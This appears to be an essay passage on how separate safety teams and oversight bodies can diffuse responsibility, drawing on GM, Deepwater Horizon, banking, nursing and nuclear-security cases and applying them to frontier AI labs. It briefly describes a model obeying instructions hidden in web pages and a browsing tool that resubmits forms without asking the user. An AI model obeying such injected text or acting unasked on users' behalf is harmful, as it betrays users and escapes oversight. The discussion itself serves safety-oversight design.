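The confusion over duties was worse among the regulators. Several agencies oversaw offshore drilling, and none had overall authority. The main one, the Minerals Management Service, had granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations that Thompson thought its officials might be as much to blame as many people at BP. Corruption was part of the reason, but the agency also had conflicting duties to promote drilling and regulate it. Thompson thought promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if every official had been honest.

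The government responded by splitting the agency into three, so that the same officials no longer had conflicting tasks. Thompson agreed with the split but thought part of the problem remained. The people who know enough to regulate drilling usually come from the same backgrounds as the people they regulate, and tend to see things as the industry does. AI has the same problem, since many of those best able to examine a frontier model have worked at a frontier lab or would like to.

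He therefore favoured adding a citizens' advisory council. An earlier federal panel had suggested councils of 10 to 20 members, including residents of the affected area, with government-funded professional staff. Alaska got one after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but a bill to require them in other regions failed in Congress. Residents would have more reason than a drilling engineer to insist on a clear answer about a blowout preventer, even though they might not understand the device.

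### Adding overseers without adding confusion

Thompson admitted that he was proposing to solve the problem of many hands by adding more people. He thought they would help if oversight was their only task and they had no interest that conflicted with it. They would also monitor how the organisation divides its duties and propose changes when the division stops working. If they neglected to do so, everyone would know whom to blame for that, even if many people had contributed to an accident.

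Overseers can also interfere with one another. If each level repeats the work of the one below, nobody knows which level should have caught a mistake, and someone can always ask who oversees the top level. Thompson proposed giving different overseers different work. Two bodies on the same level can divide the subject between them, with a rule for which prevails when they disagree. A higher body should do something other than recheck the lower one's decisions.

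He took an example from the financial crisis that began in 2007. Credit-rating agencies had given high ratings to nearly worthless securities, although some of their own analysts knew better. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave a low rating risked losing the client. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new issue of these securities. Banks would still have paid for the ratings, but they could not have shopped around for good ones. The final law left out the board.

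The board would have chosen rating agencies based on their competence and past performance, and kept a record of its choices. It would not have rated securities itself. A lab that selects its own outside testers has much the same power the banks had, even if the testers are completely separate from its engineers. Letting someone else choose the testers would remove that power without adding another layer of tests.

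### Whether structure or culture was to blame

Tim Murphy, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, blamed GM's failures on problems with accountability and culture. He argued that GM had to change either its people or its culture if employees lacked the moral fibre to do the right thing or the awareness to recognise mistakes. DeGette also wanted to know how GM would end its culture of secrecy, and did not think "structural management changes" were enough. Thompson traced many recent disasters to the structure of organisations, but he wanted overseers to watch the culture too.

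The GM case offers some support for putting structure first. The rule that made engineers responsible for costs in other models would discourage even a conscientious engineer. The nod and the salute look like bad habits, but one would also expect them where committees can discuss a problem indefinitely and none has to decide it. Telling people to stop pointing at each other would not give any of them the authority to order a recall.

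Structures that looked good on paper also failed. GM had a committee designed to notice when a fault in one system affected another, but it missed the connection. The supervisors on Deepwater Horizon had the authority that GM's committees seemed to lack, and still ignored warnings. Money was short at GM for most of the period, and cuts in engineering had left the remaining staff with more work. Valukas could not connect most individual decisions to an order from above to save money, but he did not rule out cost-cutting as a contributor to the delay.

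If structure is the main cause, a safety chief with the power to stop production should improve safety even when the workforce and budget stay the same. If financial pressure matters more, the chief will probably give in when the company is short of money, or the company will appoint someone who will. GM's reforms can't settle this, because the company dismissed people, reorganised safety and changed its message to staff within a few months. It had also come through bankruptcy by 2014, so it faced a different kind of financial pressure.

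### What failures alone can show

Investigators usually study organisations that have had accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature they find there caused the accident or is simply common. Suppose that 80 of 100 carmakers spread safety decisions over many committees and the other 20 each give them to one person. Ten carmakers take years to recall a deadly defect, and eight of those ten use committees. The failure rate is 10 percent in both groups, eight out of 80 and two out of 20. But anyone who reads only the ten accident reports will find committees in eight of them and may conclude that committees are dangerous.

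Reading more accident reports does not remove this problem. Thompson says the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the collapse of Enron and the response to Hurricane Katrina suggest similar lessons, but these are all failures too. Hindsight adds to the problem, because once an investigator knows that a switch has killed people, old emails about it look like obvious warnings. The engineer who received them in 2005 was also reading about faults that never hurt anyone.

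Accident investigations are better evidence of how an accident happened than of how often a way of assigning safety duties fails. GM's engineers did not connect the key with the airbags, and two different switches had the same part number. We can see without a comparison group that this misled the people investigating the crashes. But to find out whether a committee or a single safety chief misses fewer hazards, researchers would need to compare companies that have had accidents with similar companies that haven't.

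Some inquiries also don't identify who was responsible for a failure. The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commission instead blamed a "failure of imagination", and wrote that "information was not shared" without saying by whom. Thompson remarked that presumably everyone should be more imaginative. An agency that wants to reorganise can't do much with that advice, because it doesn't identify which job needs to change.

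Investigators could learn more if they studied prevented accidents as closely as those that happened. When OpenAI shelved the launch of Astra after it failed the company's safety tests, somebody must have run those tests, reported the results and accepted the delay. An account of who did each, and who argued against the delay, would help other labs decide which duties to assign and to whom.

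## How a separate safety function can lead everyone else to stop looking

General Motors had safety engineers, a committee for faults that crossed vehicle systems and lawyers who specialised in safety, but none of them stopped the faulty ignition switch. A defender of embedded safety work could argue that these specialists contributed to the failure, because everyone else could leave safety to them.

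This objection is stronger than Musk's charge that safety departments are powerless, which a company can answer by giving the department more power. If the problem is that other teams rely on the safety department to catch mistakes, a better department could make it worse, because people rely more on a checker they trust.

### How builders come to depend on a good safety team

Suppose the company with four teams hires ten capable safety specialists. They can delay a launch, and they report to the chief executive rather than to any of the four teams.

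The engineer who saw three failures in two hundred runs would once have spent an afternoon finding out why. Now she knows the safety team will test browsing next week with better tools than hers, so she reasonably decides to finish her feature instead.

After a year of such decisions, she is out of practice. Writing a web page that tricks a model takes some skill, and the engineers who joined during the year have never had to learn it. They would now miss flaws even if they looked for them.

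The safety team also hears less than it needs to. For example, an engineer might write a browsing tool that resubmits a failed form without asking the user. She would have mentioned this to a colleague who was helping her test it, but the safety team sends her a questionnaire with no question about failed forms.

The safety team tests the model on 500 pages and approves it. Its report covers a model that can't open the user's stored documents. A week later, the product team remembers only that the model passed, and gives it access to those documents. Some product managers at AI companies similarly assume that another team has already approved what they are launching.

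This is diffusion of responsibility again, with the safety team as the extra bystander. It also explains why engineers would rely on a department more than on each other, which the defenders' argument did not. An engineer can only guess whether another engineering team will look into a flaw, but she knows that the safety team will, because the company pays it to. In the seizure experiment, a student who believed that a doctor was also listening would have had a better excuse for not helping than one who believed the other listener was a student.

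Since the critics rely on the same idea, they can only dispute how much it matters.

### The break-even point

Suppose the builders catch 80 percent of hazards when nobody checks their work. The company adds a safety team that catches half of whatever the builders miss. If the builders stay as careful as before, the company now catches 90 percent. If they relax and catch only 60 percent, the safety team finds half of the remaining 40 percent, and the total is

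1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The company is no safer than it was before, and it is also paying for a safety team. If the builders' rate falls below 60 percent, the company would have been safer without the team.

In general, let *b* be the share of hazards that builders catch alone and *c* the share of the rest that the safety team catches. The two arrangements are equally safe when the builders' rate has fallen to

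1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *c*).

The table gives this break-even rate for several cases.

| Builders alone catch | Safety team catches 25% of the rest | Safety team catches 50% | Safety team catches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% | No limit |
| 80% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 93% | 90% | 80% |

A safety team that catches half of the hazards the builders miss does no net harm unless the builders start to miss more than twice as many as before. For a team that catches three-quarters, the threshold is four times as many. Builders who catch only half of all hazards would have to miss every hazard to miss twice as many. Builders who catch 95 percent would only have to go from missing 5 percent to missing 10 percent, which could happen without anyone noticing. So a safety team is most likely to backfire where the builders were already very good, and a weak team is more likely to backfire than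 a strong one if both make builders relax by the same amount.

The calculation assumes that the safety team is equally good at finding every kind of hazard, but it may be best at finding the ones that builders would have caught anyway. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 80 easy and 20 subtle, and careful builders catch all the easy ones and none of the subtle ones. Builders who have relaxed miss all the subtle ones and 20 of the easy ones.

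| Safety team | Total caught if builders stay careful | Total caught if builders relax |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of easy and 10% of subtle hazards | 82 | 80 |
| Catches 50% of both | 90 | 80 |
| Catches 30% of easy and 70% of subtle hazards | 94 | 80 |

Once the builders relax, each of these teams catches 20 of the 40 hazards that reach it. The team's annual report would look equally good in all three cases, but the company would be no safer in any of them than with careful builders and no safety team. The number of hazards a safety team catches is therefore poor evidence that it is making the company safer.

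The first row also shows that a company gains little from a safety team that runs much the same tests as the builders. Even if everyone stays just as careful, adding that team catches only two more hazards in every hundred. A team that looks for what builders tend to miss catches 14 more, so the company has much more to lose if the builders start to depend on it.

### More guards at nuclear plants

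After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, and described three ways this might happen.

He called one of them social shirking, in which guards watch less carefully because there are other guards. This is much the same as reliance on the checker. Another is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel better protected. A lab would be overcompensating if it released a model with riskier abilities because it had a safety team to test them.

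The remaining danger is a common-mode error, where a single cause defeats several protections at once. A guard who secretly works for the attackers could do this, and a larger force is more likely to include one. If one guard in a thousand would help an attacker, a force of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of including one, and a force of 200 has about an 18 percent chance. A safety team can have the same problem without a traitor. If it borrows the training team's collection of test pages, any trick missing from the collection will get past both teams.

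*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as it grew. Social shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. On this account, people who rely on each other do the most damage when they also share a weakness, as in the first row of the table above.

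Other specialists were less convinced. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little to do with nuclear security, and preferred to start by analyzing the risks. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, was more sympathetic. He added other ways new guards might do harm, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cited interviews with guards as some evidence that this had happened at American plants. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that a plant should think carefully about the size of its guard force, since extra guards might still make it much safer.

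That seems right, and it applies to safety teams too. Sagan identified ways a second check can fail, but finding out how often it does requires measurement.

### Experiments on people who share a check

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the few experiments that have tested for it in safety checks.

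Results are worst when people monitor the same thing at the same time. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked an automated system less often when they had a partner. In one of these simulations, two partners together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person working alone.

A safety team usually checks a model after the builders have finished, so Cymek's own two experiments are closer to the situation at a lab. She asked people to search 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. They had to move a small window over each image to bring parts of it into focus, so she could record how much of the image they searched and for how long.

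In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector could see what the other had found. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two people who each found 40 percent independently would together find about 64 percent, so the pairs showed no sign of slacking off.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw the first one's marks, which came from a script. The imaginary first inspector found every target in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed all nine in the last quarter, like a reliable colleague who has become tired.

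| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | False alarms in all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors spent clearly less time on each image than the first inspectors. They were only slightly quicker than people working alone, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as individuals.

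These results don't fit the defenders' prediction that the people who do the work first will relax because somebody will check it. If anything, the first inspectors took longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew that a partner would see their marks. In an earlier experiment on finding cracks in copper parts, people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people who didn't. The loafing that Cymek and others did find was among second inspectors who had learned that the first inspector was good.

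At a lab, the safety team may be the one that relaxes. If the training team always hands over a long and careful test report, the safety specialists may start to test the model itself less thoroughly. The company would then lose much of its second check, even if the people building the model stayed careful.

People seem to be selective about whom they rely on. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. This limits the harm, because people mostly relax when their partner really is catching nearly everything. But it leaves them exposed when a trusted partner does worse than usual or meets a new kind of hazard that their past record doesn't cover.

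Extra work may make people rely even more on an earlier checker. In two earlier experiments that Cymek describes, people ran three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, and the second checker in line checked substantially less when they could see the first checker's results. They did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Even so, pairs caught more defects than individuals.

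Reliance can also be hard to see. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot found 91 of 96 defects. Students working after it found an average of 3.3 of the five it missed, while students working alone found 4.2 of those five.

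Yet the students in both groups searched almost all of every board, took their time and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that those with the robot moved the mouse just as diligently but paid less attention to what it revealed. A manager who counted hours of testing would have found nothing wrong. Adding the robot still led to more defects being found. Together, the robot and a student found about 98 percent of the defects, while students alone found about five-sixths of the ones the researchers compared.

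Cymek's mammogram sessions lasted about an hour, and the participants had little at stake. Such experiments can test whether someone checks less carefully when a partner will check the same images, but not whether an engineer forgets over two years how to write a hostile test page. The first inspectors of the mammograms also had no other work to do, whereas a builder who skips a test can ship a feature sooner. The first checkers in the simulated chemical plant had two other tasks and still didn't cut back on checking, but they had no launch deadline. The defenders' prediction may still hold in a real company, but these experiments don't support it.

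### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, usually having two nurses confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving a risky medicine. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per thousand medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second check prevented some errors, but fewer than one might expect.

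The break-even formula shows how the figure might hide less careful work by the first nurse. If the second nurse caught half of the errors that reached her, the first must have been letting through 4.24 per thousand, 42 percent more than a nurse working alone. If the second nurse caught only 29 percent, the first had not relaxed at all. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, and the researchers doubted that such a small improvement mattered to patients.

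*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more encouraging, since it found that double-checking was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of a missed dose. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses may have double-checked more often on quiet shifts, when they were less likely to forget a dose anyway. The paper also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors, partly because most of the studies hadn't established whether the second nurse checked independently.

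The second nurse in a double-check may often not check the medication independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse hears the answer and confirms it, and warns that a signature in the record doesn't show which kind took place. Nurses were less likely to check properly when they were busy or kept being interrupted by colleagues, when no second nurse was free, or when they thought the risk was low. In a hospital simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. They most often remembered to check the dose, but fewer than half did so.

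If the second nurse usually signs off without really checking, the hospital has a false sense of protection, even if the first nurse is as careful as ever. This failure is different from the first nurse relying on the checker, but the two can easily occur together, because the first nurse may relax in the belief that a real check will follow.

### Deming's case against inspection

The statistician Deming wanted manufacturers to stop depending on inspectors. The third of his 14 points for managers, given in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, was to build quality into the product so that they no longer need to inspect everything. He used to mock the old method as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape".

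The joke's two complaints are that scraping doesn't make good toast and that the person who burnt it has no reason to turn down the heat while somebody else does the scraping. The Deming Institute quotes Deming as saying that inspection to improve quality is "too late, ineffective, costly".

At the company with four teams, the safety team could have the same role as the scraper. Two weeks before the launch, it finds that the model obeys hidden instructions. It adds a filter that blocks the most common ones, but the model still has the weakness. The data team never hears that its software manuals made the problem worse, so it adds more of them next time.

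But Deming estimated that 94 percent of troubles belonged to the system, which is management's responsibility, and he did not blame most defects on careless workers. The Institute also reproduces a passage in which he quotes a colleague, Lloyd Nelson, on a worker who stops trying because the item will be defective however carefully she works. When defects are rare, she feels obliged to do her best because her efforts make a difference. This suggests that builders may also stop looking because they have given up on a flawed process, in which case closing the safety department would not make them careful again.

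Deming's views also offer little support for making safety everyone's job and doing nothing more. Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) argues that he would have dismissed the slogan "quality is everyone's responsibility" as hogwash, because he held that quality starts in the boardroom and that front-line staff don't design the system they work in. According to Curious Cat, he also made an exception to his rule against mass inspection where safety is at stake.

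He also saw a use for inspection in ordinary production. Hunter explains in *Inspection is too late* that it can provide data on whether a process has gone wrong or whether a change has improved it. A safety team that worked this way would still test every model, but it would judge its success by whether the next model arrived with fewer flaws.

Michel Baudin, writing on his blog (2012), thinks Deming lumped together human inspection and automatic testing. He accepts that human inspection suffers from "dilution of responsibility" when several people inspect the same product. But makers of computer chips test them on automatic equipment, which gives consistent results if somebody has calibrated and programmed it properly. Much of the testing at a frontier lab is also automatic. A program set to try 10,000 hostile web pages will try the same number whatever the training team's reputation. The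 people who choose the pages or read the results, however, might still check less if the team has a good reputation.

### Three lines of defence in banks

Banks come closer than factories to the structure critics want for AI labs. Many use a system called three lines of defence. The staff who lend or trade form the first line and are supposed to manage the risks they take. Risk and compliance departments form the second line and oversee those staff. Internal auditors form the third and check whether the other two are working.

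The British Parliament set up a commission on banking standards in July 2012, after a scandal over the rigging of LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, 2013). The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that much of the system had become box-ticking, with staff following the process without using their judgement.

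The commission thought regulators had made the problem worse by accepting narrow compliance with their rules as evidence of prudent conduct. That let banks leave it to the regulator to decide what was prudent. A lab could do the same if it treated passing its own safety tests as proof that a model was safe to release.

This is the best evidence that people in a large industry can think it safer than it is even when it has separate checkers throughout. It doesn't show that banks would have behaved better without the checkers. The commission also found that risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively. Traders who could ignore a compliance officer probably didn't rely on her to catch their mistakes, and may have valued her mainly because her approval protected them from blame.

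The traders also had little reason to be careful. The commission described many bankers as taking "a one-way bet", in which they either won a huge amount or won slightly less while taxpayers and others paid for the losses. People with that incentive would take too much risk however many lines of defence the bank had.

The industry kept the model anyway. Ten years later, *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, still listed siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties the model had contributed to. The engineer who never told the safety team about the resubmitted forms is an example of siloed knowledge. FMSB suggested ways for firms to reduce these risks, but did not propose removing compliance officers.

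### What makes reliance larger or smaller

Whether other teams keep testing depends largely on who repairs the flaws that the safety team finds. Suppose a test takes the tools team a day and would reveal a serious flaw one time in ten. If the flaw reached customers, the team would lose 20 days to repairs. Without a safety team, the tools team loses two days on average by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If a safety team catches 80 percent of such flaws and fixes them itself, the tools team loses an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 20, or 0.4 days, by skipping the test. That is less than the day the test takes, so the team skips it.

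If the safety team instead sends the flaw back, and fixing it at that late stage takes the tools team 15 days, then the tools team loses an average of 0.1 × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 20), or 1.6 days, by skipping its test. The tools team goes back to running the test, although the safety team is just as good as before. But a team that expects 15 days of extra work also has a reason to hide what it knows or to argue that the flaw isn't serious.

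Sending flaws back to builders also gives them feedback, which should slow their loss of skill. An engineer who sees the page that fooled her model can write ten more like it. If she hears only that the safety team has "handled it", she learns to leave such problems to them. Cymek mentions feedback and individual accountability as possible ways to sustain people's effort.

Builders seem to work at least as hard when they know someone will see how well they did, but a checker who sees a capable colleague's results first tends to check less. A safety team could therefore run its own tests before it opens the builders' results, then compare the two. It should still ask the builders beforehand how the tool works, because otherwise it would never hear about the forms.

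Builders probably cut back on their own checks least when the safety team tests for something they know they can't test themselves. An engineer who can't check for biological weapons risks, for example, has no checks to drop when a biologist arrives. Builders are likely to cut back most when both groups can run the same test, the builders are short of time and the safety team has an excellent record.

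A lab can test which case it is in. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans of real luggage, mainly to keep screeners alert to threats they rarely see. A lab could plant known flaws in test versions of a model, then count how many the builders catch and how many of the rest the safety team catches. At least for the kinds of flaw the lab already knows how to plant, these counts would supply both numbers in the break-even formula, and repeating the test every few months would show whether the builders' catch rate was falling.

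## What people who build AI products say about who is responsible

Researchers have also asked people who build AI products whose job they think it is to deal with the risks. The fullest recent study covers product managers, who shape what goes into a product and get it ready for launch. In *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States. They presented a revised version of the paper in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on the ethics of computing.

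About half of the people surveyed were product managers, and most of the rest worked in marketing, design or engineering. Only a fifth were in the IT industry, and the researchers did not set out to sample staff at frontier labs. "Responsible AI" in this study also covers bias and privacy, which are more familiar problems than the catastrophic risks that worry the labs. Google funded the research.

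### Trusting that another team has approved it

Some interviewees had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One, whom the researchers call Peter, described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passes through on its way to market. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," he said. The people who thought this way usually worked at larger, more specialised companies.

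Critics of a general safety duty can cite Peter as someone who had influence over a product but left its risks to others. Defenders can reply that he may have felt able to do nothing because his company had specialists, which would make this a case of reliance on the checker. In the first version of the study, Smith and colleagues gave responsible AI teams and compliance departments as examples of the teams that product managers had in mind.

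Peter may also have been right, since the researchers did not check whether his colleagues had approved the tool. If his colleagues had reviewed it properly, he was only leaving the job to the people who do it. The danger is that he would have behaved the same way if nobody had reviewed it.

Another interviewee, Michael, described a system that would have let Peter find out. At Michael's company, anyone who wants to use a dataset files a request in a shared tool, giving the licence terms and how the data was collected. Once the request is approved, its number goes into the product's record. Somebody in Peter's position could look up the number, but wouldn't learn from it how carefully anyone had looked at the data.

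It is hard to say how common Peter's attitude is. The abstract of the first version listed it among the things most respondents reported, but the 2026 version attributes it to "some participants" and gives no count. The survey did not ask whether people thought another team was dealing with the problem. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals, and acknowledged that this may have attracted people with an unusual interest in responsible AI. If so, the attitude could be more common among product managers in general than among those interviewed.

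Interviews can also reveal people's reliance on others only when they notice it in themselves. Peter noticed his, but the students in the seizure experiment did not.

### What the survey measured

The survey asked respondents what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly and what they did about it. They could choose as many answers as they liked.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Difficulties** | |
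| Unclear what responsibility looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| Unclear about expectations or relevance to their role | 17% |
| **Actions** | |
| Protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking ethics training | 43% |
| Testing for bias | 30% |
| Auditing the tools | 25% |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the AI misbehave) | 14% |
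| No action | 20% |

Many more people were unsure what responsible use involves than were unsure how it related to their own job. Naming an owner would help with the uncertainty about jobs, but the owner could be just as unsure as everyone else about what responsible use involves. An interviewee called Jae said, "A lot of people don't know what to test." These people need what Deming called rules for action.

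The 17 percent does not measure diffusion of responsibility, though. Peter seems to have been fairly confident that the job was somebody else's, so he might not have chosen that answer. The 77 percent is also less reliable than it looks, because 27 percent said they had no difficulties, and the two figures add up to more than 100 percent. Either some people chose both answers or one of the figures is wrong.

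People who were unclear about what their company expected of them were more uncomfortable raising concerns than everyone else (3.2 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale). They also seemed more worried about being labelled troublemakers, but that difference could be due to chance. An engineer who isn't sure that safety is part of her job has to defend her right to raise a concern as well as the concern itself.

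The question was about what these people did when using generative AI tools, so the figure for adversarial testing does not mean that 86 percent of them launched untested products. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise meeting notes has little reason to run adversarial tests on it first. Some of the 20 percent who took no action may have had equally harmless uses.

The actions people took most often suggest what a general duty to be responsible can achieve. Smith and colleagues distinguish actions that one person can take with little effort, such as keeping customers' data out of a chatbot, from those that need a team, tools and a manager's approval, such as audits and adversarial tests. Telling everyone to be responsible may well lead to more of the first kind, but it is unlikely to produce a team of testers, because most product managers can't create one on their own.

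They also have little to gain from trying. Genevieve Smith (2025), the study's lead author, reported in the World Economic Forum article *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* that only 19 percent of respondents had incentives to use generative AI responsibly. Jae said that promotions depended on shipping products. Such rewards can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

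### What "fourteen times" means

Smith and colleagues report that the odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times higher where a company had a policy on generative AI. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean that testing was 14.44 times more likely.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10 percent of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 1.6, which is a chance of 1.6/2.6, or about 62 percent. People with a policy would then be about six times as likely to test, not fourteen. The result depends on the starting point:

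| Chance of testing without a policy | Chance with a policy | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 11 |
| 5% | 43% | 9 |
| 10% | 62% | 6 |

The first row may be closest to the truth, because only 14 percent of all respondents did adversarial testing. Ignoring the study's adjustments for company size and industry, the first row would fit that total if nearly 60 percent of respondents had a policy, while the last row would fit only if about 8 percent did. If the first row is right, most people with a policy still did no adversarial testing.

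The 14 percent also amounts to only about 43 people. If two or three of them had no policy, a few different answers would have changed the ratio a lot.

The same problem affects the study's figures on leadership. Smith wrote that where an organisation had AI principles and support from its leaders, product managers were nearly three times as likely to work with colleagues who specialise in responsible AI or user safety. For safeguards such as bias tests, she gave a figure of 2.4 times. *Gen AI Survey Report*, an unsigned statistical analysis that matches the study's results, lets readers work out the percentages. Where leaders had expressed a commitment to responsible AI, 54 percent of product managers worked with such colleagues, compared with 29 percent elsewhere. For bias tests, the figures were 41 and 22 percent. In both cases the difference is large, but the higher figure is less than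 double the lower one.

None of this shows that policies or committed leaders cause people to test. A company that sets up a testing team may write a policy at the same time, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the two may be parts of one strategy. Each person also reported both her company's policies and her own actions. Someone interested in AI risks is more likely to run tests and to know that her company has a policy.

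### Ethics staff before and after companies hired them

People in the industry described similar problems before ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2019) quoted the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury on what she called "moral outsourcing", in which each person passes responsibility to the group. She said people often feel like "a cog in a machine".

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which Chowdhury also co-wrote, drew on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. One said that raising the subject at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" More than half were doing this work alone, and 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs.

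Some of these volunteers found possible bias in models that were about to be deployed, and in several cases their company created a full-time team only after that. Some people will therefore act when nobody has given them the job, as many did in the volunteer's dilemma experiments. But the volunteers sometimes put their careers at risk, and many had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. A company that relies on volunteers is protected only in the areas where someone cares enough to do the work.

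By the time of the next study, more companies had hired people for this work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviews give some support to the defenders of embedded safety work. Some people on product teams saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to do it.

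Other product teams ignored the specialists altogether. A director at a large technology company, whom the researchers call Siva, had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. His concern about the workload was reasonable. He also said that ethical problems "rarely surface" at such a well-managed company, but academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times. Siva can't have been relying on a fairness team he never used, so closing it would not have made him more careful.

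The ethics staff complained mostly about their lack of power. Product teams often consulted them just before a launch, when there was little time to change anything, and managers could refuse to delay. Ali said in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) that an ethics worker who approaches product teams as an equal "can simply be ignored". Her paper cites a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

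One man, called Dave in the study, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. If a serious problem had come up around a launch, he would have been the one to notice it and would have had to speak out without protection. He said that people in this position are often too junior to decide whether a product should launch.

Because ethics staff had no formal power, they depended on personal relationships, which made reorganisations especially disruptive. Each time a company reshuffled its teams, they could lose the engineers and managers they had spent months winning over. An intern called James had three bosses in three months. Staff with a formal right to review a product would lose less, because a new manager would have to deal with them anyway.

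Ali favoured giving ethics staff that right. Some companies already had a version of it, in which a product team assessed a new idea's likely effects and the ethics team reviewed the assessment. For sensitive uses, such as advising judges on bail, the two teams then worked together. She warned that product teams could treat this as a checklist, ticking off the steps they are willing to take and ignoring the harder questions.

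Even with more authority, ethics workers would still have had to decide what to require. When one recommended tools for measuring how well a model worked for different groups of people, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. Most respondents in the later survey of people in product roles had the same difficulty.

Smith and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lancaster and colleagues on how AI professionals see their accountability for reducing bias. Its title includes the words "it's everybody's role to speak up. but not everyone will". People can accept a general duty and still expect some of their colleagues to neglect it. That expectation may be useful because, by the logic of the volunteer's dilemma, someone who expects her colleagues to stay silent has more reason to speak up than someone who, like Peter, thinks they have already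 dealt with the matter.

### What people in different roles look for

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a larger survey on AI ethics, conducted in August and September 2024, that covered many more jobs. Its 414 respondents came from 43 countries, and about three-quarters had experience developing AI. Of those with experience, 68 percent said they considered ethical principles in their work often or always, and only 2 percent said never. People may exaggerate how often they do this, but few of them rejected the duty.

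They looked for different things depending on their job. About 92 percent of quality testers, and the same share of security and privacy staff, said they considered ethics at least occasionally, compared with 85 percent of developers. But the testers and security staff gave much less attention to most principles other than data protection. Security staff mainly dealt with encryption and control over who could see the data. Developers checked the model's output and how well it worked for different groups of people, while managers wrote guidelines and often led risk assessments.

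Everyone can therefore be thinking about ethics while no one examines a particular hazard. For example, the invented company's model follows instructions hidden in web pages. Checking the encryption would not reveal this flaw, because the model has permission to read the files it sends away. Testing for bias might not reveal it either.

The experienced group included only 20 testers and 13 security specialists, so the gap between 92 and 85 percent could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 414 were ethicists or lawyers, too few to show how dedicated staff differ from everyone else.

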